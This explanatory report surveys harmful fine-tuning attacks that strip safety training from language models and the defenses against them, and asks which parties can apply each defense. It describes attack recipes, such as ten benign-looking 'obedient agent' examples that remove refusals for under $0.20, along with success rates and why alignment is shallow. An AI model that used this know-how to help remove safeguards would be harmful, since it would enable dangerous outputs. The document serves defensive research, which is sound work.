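# Fine-tuning defenses that require control of base-model training

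## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and who runs the service

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a small set of examples so that it does a particular job better, such as grading survey answers or replying to customers in a company's house style. Several companies sell this as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of a model on them, and the customer uses the result. The same process can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, even when the customer doesn't intend it.

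A company that trained its own model can make the safety training harder to remove before any customer fine-tunes the model. It can also retire a model that attackers have learned to break and train a replacement. A company that fine-tunes a model somebody else trained and published has to work mostly with the customer's data, the settings of the run, the model's outputs and the customer's account. Defenses that require control of base-model training are those that seem available only to a company that trained its own model.

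### How a model learns to refuse

A language model uses a large collection of numbers, its weights, to turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The developer sets the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. A version saved at this point, called a pretrained checkpoint, will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. In alignment, the developer trains the model on demonstrations of good answers, and usually also rewards it for answers that people prefer, until it follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones.

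A customer's run normally starts from this second, safety-trained model. "Base model" here means the model that a customer's run starts from, although research papers often use the phrase for the pretrained checkpoint.

The standard way to tune is supervised fine-tuning, which developers also use in the alignment stage. Each example pairs a prompt x with the response y that the model ought to give. Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, define for a single example as a sum over the L tokens of the response. In simplified notation:

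loss(x, y) = − Σ log p(yₗ | x, y₁ … yₗ₋₁), for l = 1 to L

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the response so far. A token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.001 adds about 6.9, so the least likely tokens contribute most. For each batch of examples, the training software calculates how to change the weights to reduce the loss, then changes them slightly. Each change is called an update step, and the learning rate scales its size. A full pass through the examples is an epoch. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for keeping its refusals, so they survive only to the extent that the updates happen not to affect them.

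A fine-tuning run doesn't have to change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has nearly 17 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA update to it consists of two thin matrices with about 131,000 entries in total. *LoRA* (2021) reported that the method could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The result is an adapter, a file of often just a few hundred megabytes, according to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), and users can swap adapters in and out over one base model.

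### Four parties and one tuning job

Besides the customer, three kinds of organization matter. A closed-model vendor, such as OpenAI, trains a model, keeps its weights private and sells access to it. An open-weight developer, such as Meta with its Llama models, publishes the weights for anyone to download. A host, such as Together AI, fine-tunes or runs open-weight models that it did not train.

Some companies have more than one of these roles. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model that Microsoft did not train. Meta describes its own service for tuning Llama models, where customers can either use the tuned model on Meta's servers or download it.

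OpenAI's guide describes roughly how a fine-tuning job runs at a closed-model vendor, though the company has closed its service to new users and is winding it down. The customer uploads a file of at least ten examples and picks a base model and a training method. The job record lists the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. OpenAI trains the model on its own machines, which takes minutes or hours. It keeps the weights and gives the customer a model ID to use in requests.

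OpenAI also checks both the training files and the finished model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, customers complain that OpenAI rejected their training files as unsafe. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a finished model failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier run on the same data had passed.

A job at a host looks much the same to the customer. The checks in Together AI's *Fine-tuning quickstart* concern the training file's format: broken text encoding, malformed lines and messages without a role. The customer has more control over the settings. Besides setting the epochs, batch size and learning rate, the customer can choose between training an adapter, which is the default, and fine-tuning every weight, and can turn off the cap that normally limits the size of an update. Together AI's *Overview*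 adds that customers can bring a model from Hugging Face, a public repository, if the catalog lacks the one they want. They can run the tuned model on Together AI's servers or download it.

The two services differ most before and after fine-tuning. The vendor pretrained and aligned the model, and it keeps the tuned weights. The host did neither kind of training, and once a customer has downloaded the weights, the host can no longer filter the model's outputs or switch the model off. During fine-tuning, the host has much the same powers as the vendor. It can inspect the training file, restrict the settings and choose the training software.

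### The experiments of 2023, and one from 2026

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they used OpenAI's public service, where they could change only the number of epochs. For Llama-2 they updated all the weights themselves. Before and after each run, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

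The runs used three kinds of training data. The first paired openly harmful requests with answers that complied. The second consisted of ten examples containing nothing that a filter would flag. They taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" and trained it to begin its replies to innocent requests with a cheerful promise to obey. The third came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

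| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

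(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2, ten examples amounted to five update steps, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that the tuned models also helped with bombs and malware, although no one had trained them on those tasks. The researchers infer that tuning had removed the guardrails on behavior the model was already capable of. The harmless datasets did less damage, but they matter more for everyday business because a customer who uploads such data has no reason to suspect a problem.

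Both models are long out of date, but the weakness persists in newer ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 update steps. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand brought the starting rate to zero but did not prevent a sharp rise. These results are much worse than the 2023 results for Alpaca, but the settings were also harsher, with a higher learning rate and five epochs. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates make the damage worse.

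With the same number of examples, LoRA adapters weakened safety training far less. The rate for Llama-3.1 was only 2.4%, but it rose to 44.8% with 5,000 examples. On Qwen2.5 it reached only 9.1%. Using an adapter therefore gives some protection in small runs, and how much remains in larger ones depends on the model.

Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction in models with up to 32 billion weights after one epoch of LoRA tuning on Dolly, though the learning rate was unusually high.

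### Why a small update is enough

Five or six update steps can undo safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known explanation, arguing that alignment mostly changes how a response begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful test requests. Those words are usually enough to produce a full refusal, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. Even a model that has only been pretrained has learned this pattern. The pretrained Llama-2 checkpoint gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time when it wrote the whole reply itself, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

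The researchers then compared the safety-trained model with its pretrained checkpoint by measuring the gap between their predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) at each token of a set of harmful answers. The gap was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a safety-trained model is past the first few tokens of a harmful answer, it behaves much like a model with no safety training. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful continuation 42.1% of the time.

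The alignment stage produces this shallowness because it gives the model almost no practice at refusing once it has started a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations do not write answers that begin by helping to build a bomb and then break off to refuse. Such cases are also rare in methods that reward the model's own answers, because the model soon learns to open with a refusal.

A safety-trained model gives a very low probability to a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", so in a fine-tuning attack those tokens account for most of the loss and produce the largest updates. In a run on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two update steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the response. Harmless data may have a similar but weaker effect, since it also consists of prompts that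 get a direct answer.

If this account is right, protecting the opening of a response should protect the model. The researchers tested this by changing the training objective to keep the probabilities of the first five response tokens close to those of the original model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective. After fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarizing dialogues, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, with almost no loss in summary quality. These results are fairly strong evidence for the account. Any company that controls the training software could try this defense, even if it did not train the base model.

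Guo and colleagues found compatible evidence inside the network. After harmless tuning, the internal signal for refusing was still there, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it in the last layers. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the tuned model at the first position of the response restored 96.9% of its original lean toward refusal. After a run on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero. The tuned model apparently still recognized harmful requests but had lost the link between recognizing and declining them, and that link was easy both to break and to restore.

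### The vendor's supposed advantage

Closed-model vendors may be able to defend their tuning services better than hosts can, because they control every stage from pretraining to the tuned weights. Much of the research assumes this control. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that sorts defenses by the stage at which they act, assumes a defender with full control over alignment, tuning and deployment. A vendor has that control, while a host has only part of it. Stanford HAI (2024) suggested that closed models might lend themselves better to future defenses, perhaps with some loss of customer privacy.

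This claim still needs testing. OpenAI had all of that control in 2023, but the checks on its fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. The Stanford brief concluded that removing guardrails was as easy and cheap for closed models as for open ones.

Hosts may be able to do more than the division of labor suggests. When Qi and colleagues tried in 2024 to make Llama-2's safety training reach deeper into the response, they could not rerun Meta's alignment stage, because Meta has not published it. Instead, they trained the released weights further, using 256 safety examples and some ordinary ones to preserve the model's usefulness. The five-token trick that had worked 42.1% of the time now worked 2.8% of the time. Any host could do the same to the models in its catalog. The improved model also lost less of its safety in harmless tuning runs, but it remained vulnerable to tuning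 on harmful data. To show an advantage over hosts, a vendor would need safety training that survives harmful tuning because of something only the original developer could have done.

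## Which defenses need control of base-model training

Researchers usually sort defenses against harmful fine-tuning by when they act. The summary table in the survey by Huang and colleagues groups 38 methods into four stages, with one in pretraining, 11 in alignment, 17 in fine-tuning and nine after fine-tuning.

A pretraining defense changes what the model learns, for example by removing dangerous texts from the training corpus. Most alignment-stage defenses are forms of hardening, in which the trainer anticipates a harmful tuning run and adjusts the weights so that a real one makes little progress. Some set a "collapse trap", which makes the model lose its general abilities if it learns to comply with harmful requests.

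Fine-tuning-stage defenses change the customer's fine-tuning run. They may keep the tuned model close to the original, mix in safety examples, change the instructions that accompany each prompt, or screen out harmful examples. Post-fine-tuning defenses repair the model after the run.

The stages classify these defenses only loosely. Vaccine, an alignment-stage method, and LAT, a repair method, solve the same optimization problem. Both search for weights that keep the model safe even under the worst small disturbance to its internal signals, Vaccine before the customer's run and LAT after it. The survey also counts Security Vectors as a repair method, although much of it happens during the run. The trainer loads a removable set of weights that already produces harmful behavior, so that the model has little left to learn from the harmful examples, and removes those weights at the end.

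Sorting by stage also leaves out who can use each defense. An appendix to the survey sets out five attack scenarios and who controls what in each, but none describes a host that tunes somebody else's model for a customer it cannot trust. The closest is a company that deploys an open model in which the publisher has hidden a backdoor. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing defenses, describes hardening as something done to a model "during its original alignment" and assumes that platforms fully control the alignment data, but neither description fits such a host.

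### A definition and four needs

A defense requires control of base-model training if a party that holds only the released weights and the customer's job cannot apply it. The job includes the training file, the settings, the software that runs the training and the resulting tuned weights. Applying a defense means carrying out its procedure, whether or not the defense then works well. If necessary, the party can use public or newly written data in place of the developer's own.

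Four things that a defense may need decide the answer.

Some defenses must be applied before pretraining ends, so only the company that pretrains the model can use them. The survey mentions just two. One is filtering the corpus, as the Deep Ignorance project did. The other is an optimizer called GO, which aims to widen the region of weights within which a model keeps its abilities.

**The original alignment data.** A developer might choose its safety examples with future tuning jobs in mind. Huang and colleagues cite Lei Hsiung and others, who found that safety training was more fragile when the alignment data resembled the customer's data and recommended more varied alignment data. A host can't measure that resemblance if the developer has kept the alignment data private, and it can't change which examples the developer used.

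**Write access to the weights before the customer's run** is the ability to change the model the run starts from. Anyone who has downloaded open weights has it, though a license may limit what they can do with the modified model.

Whoever controls the fine-tuning run can change the training objective, add or drop examples, cap the learning rate and alter the tuned weights before the customer receives them. An open-weight developer gives up this control by publishing the model.

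A host has write access and normally controls the fine-tuning run. Under the definition, it can therefore use a defense unless that defense requires influence over pretraining or something from the original training that the developer has not published.

The table below applies these distinctions to ten families of defense. In the table, the open-weight developer publishes weights but runs no tuning service, and the customer has downloaded an open model to tune independently. A customer who instead uploads a file to a tuning service can still filter that file or add safety examples to it.

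| Defense family | Stage | What it needs | Closed-model vendor | Open-weight developer | Host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining corpus | Pretraining | A say before pretraining ends | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reselecting the original safety examples | Alignment | Original alignment data | Yes | Yes | Only if the data is public | Only if the data is public |
| Hardening by further training, including collapse traps | Alignment | Write access before the run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
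| Hardening by arithmetic on the weights | Alignment | Write access and the pretrained checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Only if the checkpoint is public | Only if the checkpoint is public |
| Keeping the tuned model close to the original | Fine-tuning | Control of the run | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety data mixing | Fine-tuning | Control of the run | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering or reweighting the customer's examples | Fine-tuning | Control of the run | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
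| Changing the standing instructions | Fine-tuning and use | Control of the run and of serving | Yes | No | Yes, while it serves the model | Yes |
| Repair using the tuned model and safety data | After fine-tuning | The tuned weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repair using aligned and unaligned copies | After fine-tuning | The tuned weights and both earlier copies | Yes | No | Only if both copies are public | Only if both copies are public |

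A "yes" for the customer offers little protection when the customer is the attacker, who will leave the defense out. The table also doesn't rank the families by how well they work, because published results are hard to compare. Of 24 recent defenses that Hossain and colleagues examined, more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

### Alignment-stage work by outsiders

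Outsiders did most of the published work on alignment-stage defenses, using open models, which suggests that a model's original developer is not the only one who can apply them.

Three of the survey's 11 alignment-stage methods (RepNoise, TAR and RSN-Tune) started from models that had already had safety training. The other eight started from unaligned models, which the researchers then aligned themselves. Huang and colleagues think an unaligned start is a cleaner test, because if a defense seems to work on a finished chat model, the cause may be an undisclosed step in the developer's alignment stage. A host can also start from an unaligned model, since it can download a published pretrained checkpoint as easily as a university can.

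*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that outsiders can apply these defenses to finished models. The team hardened four chat models released by other organizations: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They applied six defenses to each model. Five were designed as fine-tuning defenses, and the team adapted the sixth from a method for making a model forget dangerous biology. They had no access to any developer's alignment data. Instead, they used public collections, mainly BeaverTails, a large set of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers, and had GPT-4o-mini write refusals when a method needed them. Long attacks removed most of the protection, but the study did not compare hardening by outsiders with hardening by the original developers, so it gives no reason to think that the developers would have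 done better.

Papers on the customer's fine-tuning run make similar assumptions about data. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service provider keeps one set of harmful questions paired with refusals and another paired with harmful answers, and notes that both are available from public sources.

Surgery is a defense that targets attention heads, the parts of a network that set how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct most of their attention to a single token, usually the first. For each head, the researchers took the average attention on that token when the model processed harmful answers and subtracted the average when it processed refusals. As the share of harmful training data rose, more heads had a positive difference. Surgery adds a penalty for positive differences to the training objective when a customer fine-tunes the model. On released chat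 models from three developers, the rate of harmful answers was 5.5 to 11.4 percentage points lower on average with Surgery than with six other defenses. A host could apply it to most of the models it offers without anyone else's cooperation.

The need for original alignment data is therefore mostly hypothetical for now. Academic researchers don't have access to this data, so the published methods use public substitutes. Vendors may have better methods that use their private data, but any such methods are not in this literature.

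### Antibody, a defense in two halves

Antibody (Nguyen et al.) is harder to classify because it acts at two stages. It hardens the model before any customer fine-tunes it, then changes how the model learns during each customer's run.

In the first half, the trainer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while steering its weights toward a region where small changes barely reduce the loss on harmful answers. Harmful examples then produce only small updates when the customer's run begins. Small updates can still add up over a long run, so the second half gives each example a weight. For a prompt x with the customer's response y, the training software calculates a score:

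r = log [ p(y | x) / p(refusal | x) ]

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to a response, and the refusal is a stock phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request". A safety-trained model should find the refusal more likely than a harmful answer, which gives a low score. For a math problem it should find the solution more likely. The software turns the scores into weights within each batch:

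weight of example i = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

An example that scores five points below another gets about 1/148 of the other's weight. The software recalculates the weights at every step, so useful examples gain influence as the model gets better at the customer's task.

Harmful examples that slip through the scheme make the model more willing to comply, which raises the weight of later harmful examples. To counter this, the hardening half of the scheme simulates a small harmful update and trains the model to keep refusing after it.

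Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 training examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest grade-school math problems. Each row below adds one part to the previous row. The harmful-answer rate is the share of replies to 699 malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged.

| Training | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment and tuning | 23.9% | 10.9% |
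| With hardening | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| With reweighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With rehearsed refusals | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The result was weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where the full method cut harmful answers only from 39.5% to 24.2%. The method also failed at high learning rates, with harmful answers beginning to climb steeply at ten times the default. This matters for any service that lets customers choose the learning rate.

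Antibody needs write access before the fine-tuning run and control of the run itself. It does not need the original alignment data. The researchers built their safety data from BeaverTails and ran each experiment on a single GPU. By the definition above, Antibody therefore does not require control of base-model training, even though half of it belongs to the alignment stage. A vendor or a host can apply all of it, but an open-weight developer can apply only the hardening, so Zloczower and colleagues leave the reweighting out of their analysis of released models.

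A host would still be taking a risk, because Nguyen and colleagues aligned their models themselves and did not test whether the hardening works as well on a chat model that someone else trained. They also did not test the reweighting by itself on a model with ordinary safety training, which would be the easiest version for a host to adopt.

An open-weight developer could also, in principle, publish a hardened model and leave a separate company that hosts fine-tuning to supply the other half of the defense. Nguyen and colleagues paired Booster, another hardening method, with Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety data during fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, the combination averaged 1.8% harmful answers over three tasks, compared with 1.3% for Antibody. On Gemma-2-9B, it did better than Antibody (2.7% against 4.7%).

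### When the answer depends on what the developer published

Some methods need the model's weights from before safety training. Resta and Safe LoRA, which repair fine-tuned models, compare these with the aligned weights to find the change that made the model safe. *LoX* (2025) uses the same comparison to harden a model before fine-tuning. It amplifies the main directions of that change and requires no additional training.

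Whether these methods need control of base-model training depends on the model. Meta published both the pretrained and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, so any host can subtract one from the other. If a developer releases only the chat version, a host needs the developer's help to use the same method. The host could instead make its own unaligned copy by fine-tuning the chat version to stop refusing, which takes only a few update steps. But the difference between the two copies would then reflect the host's short run and might miss much of what the developer's safety training changed.

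An open-weight developer can widen or narrow a host's defense options even after training has ended by choosing which files to publish. Releasing the pretrained checkpoint also creates a risk, because an attacker who starts from it has no safety training to remove.

### When customers write the training loop

Huang and colleagues' assumption that customers control only their data was already too narrow for Together AI, whose customers set the learning rate and the number of epochs. Some services, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, even let customers write the training loop while the company supplies the machines.

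On a service like that, the customer chooses the training objective. The company can't rely on reweighting, safety data mixing or a penalty like Surgery's, because the customer's code can leave them out. It can still choose which model the run starts from, inspect the data that passes through its machines, and test or repair the tuned weights before serving them. Hardening is therefore more valuable to the company, since it is in place before the customer's code runs. But it also has to withstand more, because the customer can train for longer and at a higher learning rate.

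A closed-model vendor that offered the same freedom would lose the same defenses, because it would no longer control the fine-tuning run, even though it pretrained the model.

### What a host can't do and what it may not want to do

Very little is strictly impossible for a host, which could pretrain its own model, though that would make it a developer. But it can't remove text from a corpus on which the developer has already trained the model, or reselect safety examples it has never seen.

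A host could do much more if it paid to harden models itself. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the hardening half of Antibody took 5.8 hours on one GPU for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with one hour for ordinary alignment. At that rate, a host could harden 100 models of that size in about 580 GPU-hours, a modest amount for a company that rents out GPUs. Models with hundreds of billions of weights would cost far more to harden, and the host would have to repeat the work for each new release.

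Hardening is less practical for models that customers bring themselves. Antibody's tuning run took less than half an hour, and hardening an unfamiliar model first would make the customer wait about 13 times as long.

Extra computation adds up faster when it is repeated for every job. Antibody's reweighting lengthened each run from 0.26 to 0.46 hours. SEAL, a filtering method, trains a separate selector for each customer's dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is largely wasted effort when a dataset is used only once. Huang and colleagues say providers rarely repeat the whole alignment stage after each job because it takes too much computing and may undo some of the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

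Data licenses add a further expense. BeaverTails and Alpaca, which Zloczower and colleagues used to build their defenses, carry non-commercial licenses, and two of the six defenses they tested have public code with no declared license. A commercial host would probably have to write or buy its own examples. The set need not be large, since Antibody still held harmful answers to an average of 6.4% over three tasks with only 1,000 prompts in its safety data, compared with 1.3% for the full set of nearly 5,000.

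Customers may also object to the defense itself because it can weaken the model. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge preferred the tuned model's answers to reference answers 61.4% of the time after ordinary training and 58.1% of the time with Antibody. Hardening can do much more damage. When Zloczower and colleagues applied a method called VAA to Zephyr, the model's average score on four standard tests fell from 66.4% to 42.5% before any attack. Customers who order a run on a well-known open model probably expect the published weights and may not want a weaker version under the same name.

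When a model's weights are public, a dissatisfied customer can take the original weights to another host or tune them on their own hardware. Customers of a closed-model vendor can't do this, so the vendor can impose a slower run, a lower learning rate or a slightly weaker model with less risk of losing them. This advantage comes from keeping the weights private and would be just as large if another company had trained the model.

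## Hardening a model during alignment

To harden a model, the trainer has to guess what a later harmful fine-tuning run will look like and build that guess into the training loss.

A successful attack must produce a model that complies with harmful requests and still reasons and writes well enough to be useful. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen methods by which of these two outcomes they mainly try to prevent. Twelve aim to stop the model from learning harmful behavior, which the team calls anchoring. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, are collapse traps, which aim to make an attacked model lose its ability to reason and write well. The team calls this self-destruction.

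### Four templates for the training loss

The same team reduces the fifteen methods to four templates. In their notation, θ stands for all the model's weights, and three losses measure what the model does:

- L_h, the harmful loss, is the average prediction loss on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. An attacker tries to lower it.
- L_s, the safety loss, is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals.
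- L_c, the capability loss, is the loss on ordinary tasks.

The alignment loss, L_align, is L_s + L_c. Each template changes it or adds to it.

| Template | Loss that the trainer minimizes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λ L_c(θ) | Vaccine |
| Removing harmful information | L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h) | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h) | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
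| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c) | SEAM, SDD |

D_h is a set of harmful examples, and D_c is a set of ordinary ones. The numbers λ, α and β determine how much each term counts.

In the robust-basin formula, δ is a small disturbance to the model's weights or activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next), and Δ is the set of disturbances that the trainer considers. The trainer finds the most damaging one and lowers the loss under it. In the removal formula, the minus sign rewards a high loss on harmful text, and R_purge penalizes useful information in the activations when the model reads such text.

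SimAttack briefly simulates a harmful fine-tuning run and produces the weights θ′. The method is anchoring if the penalty R is high when the attacked model complies with harmful requests, and self-destruction if R is high when the attacked model still works well on ordinary text. L_couple directly links progress on harmful examples to worse performance on ordinary ones, without simulating an attack.

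The templates simplify the methods. The published losses of Vaccine and Booster have no separate term for ordinary tasks, although Zloczower and colleagues write that every method includes a capability term. Both methods use alignment data that consists only of harmful requests with safe answers.

### Vaccine: refusals that survive a disturbance

Vaccine, RepNoise, TAR and Booster all date from 2024, and their tests used models that are now several generations old. Vaccine came first and was based on an experiment in which Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) aligned Llama2-7B and then fine-tuned it on SST2, a sentiment classification task for short texts, with different shares of harmful examples mixed in. They compared the model's activations on the alignment prompts before and after each run. The more harmful examples a run contained, the further the activations moved and the higher the loss on refusals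 rose. The researchers concluded that this drift breaks the alignment, although they showed only that the drift and the loss increase together.

Their remedy is to practice refusing while something disturbs the activations. Vaccine looks for weights that solve this problem:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the average loss on refusals, with ε added to the activations ]

Here ε contains one disturbance for each layer, ‖ε‖ is their combined size, and ρ is the largest size allowed. Every update step takes two passes through the network. The first finds, for each layer l, the gradient g_l, which is the direction in which a change to that layer's activations would raise the loss fastest. The trainer then sets

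ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

so that the L layers share a total disturbance of size ρ. The second pass runs the same batch with these disturbances in place, and the trainer updates the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

Vaccine needs only refusal data. It increased the time per step for Llama2-7B from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds and added about 0.1 GB of memory. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), however, describes the memory overhead as significant because Vaccine has to store activations, gradients and perturbations for every layer. It proposes perturbing only selected layers.

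Vaccine gave modest protection. After fine-tuning on 1,000 SST2 examples, 10% of them harmful, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers 48.2% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a model with ordinary alignment. Its accuracy on the customer's task was slightly lower, at 93.8% compared with 94.4%. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers 56.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for ordinary alignment. Even after fine-tuning without harmful examples, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers 42.4% of the time, so its alignment was weak to begin with.

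Choosing the worst disturbance mattered. One setting that used random noise instead gave 56.0% harmful answers and 73.8% task accuracy, compared with 49.0% and 93.6% for the calculated disturbance at the default strength.

### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from the view that safety training leaves a model's information about harmful tasks intact and merely routes around it. An attacker then only has to restore the connection. RepNoise tries to remove the information itself, using a loss with three parts:

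loss = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the loss on harmless examples, which the trainer keeps low to preserve the model's abilities. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers with a minus sign, so training raises that loss. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. Maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two collections of samples, estimates that distance at each layer.

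RepNoise needs harmful requests paired with both safe and unsafe answers, which its developers acknowledge makes data collection more expensive. It also takes longer than ordinary alignment and uses more GPU memory. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured 2.69 hours versus 0.54 hours for Llama2-7B, and 72 GB versus 49 GB.

Rosati and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7b-chat and attacked it with up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by averaging a classifier's output. At the lowest of three learning rates, 10,000 pairs raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to 0.74, but the hardened model's only to 0.12. At the highest rate, the undefended model scored 0.73 and the hardened model 0.12. Training the model on 10,000 extra refusals before the attack made no difference, as it still scored about 0.75 afterward.

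Hardening barely changed the model's ordinary ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and it learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the original model did.

The team also repeated the hardening with some layers frozen. A 1,000-example attack then brought the score to 0.73 when the first ten or so layers had been frozen, as if there had been no defense, but only to 0.10 when the last dozen had been frozen. This supports the idea that the change must reach deep into the network, and it fits the earlier finding that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response. But the removal depends on the harmful data used for hardening. It held against types of harm left out of that data, as long as the examples came from BeaverTails, but questions from another dataset could break it.

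### Booster: slowing the fall in harmful loss

Booster comes from the same group at Georgia Tech as Vaccine. Where Vaccine disturbs the activations, Booster imitates one step of the attack. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss at the current weights. The trainer minimizes

L_s(θ) + λ [ L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − α g / ‖g‖) ]

The expression θ − α g / ‖g‖ gives the weights after one harmful step of fixed length α, so the bracketed term is the amount by which an attacker's step would reduce the harmful loss. If the step reduces the loss from 2.0 to 1.7, the bracketed term equals 0.3, and with the default λ of 5 it adds 1.5 to the training loss.

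For a short step, the harmful loss falls by approximately α‖g‖, the length of the step times the steepness of the slope. Since α is fixed, the trainer can reduce the fall only by making the harmful gradient smaller. A smaller gradient slows a real attack by an amount that depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the attacker's update is ηg, so a smaller gradient makes each update shorter and also reduces the gain per unit of length. The fall per step is about η‖g‖², so halving the gradient cuts it to about a quarter. Attackers more often use optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale updates so that a small gradient still moves the weights a normal distance. The fall per step is then roughly proportional to the gradient, so halving the gradient cuts the fall only by about half. In a run that mixes harmful and ordinary examples, a smaller harmful gradient also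 has less influence on the direction of each update.

Booster slows the learning of harmful answers during an attack but does not make them especially unlikely at the start. Huang and colleagues found that the loss on harmful answers was initially lower after Booster than after ordinary alignment. During an attack, the Booster model's loss fell slowly and the ordinary model's fell quickly. After 2,000 steps, the ordinary model's loss was well below the Booster model's.

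Each update step needs three gradients: one on refusals, one on harmful answers at the current weights, and one on the same harmful answers after the imaginary step. An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so the method treats the term that requires them as constant. On Llama2-7B, Booster took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary alignment, and used about 8.5 GB more memory. The researchers used 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful examples, but 50 harmful examples protected the model about as well. With 20, the attacked model gave harmful answers 54% of the time.

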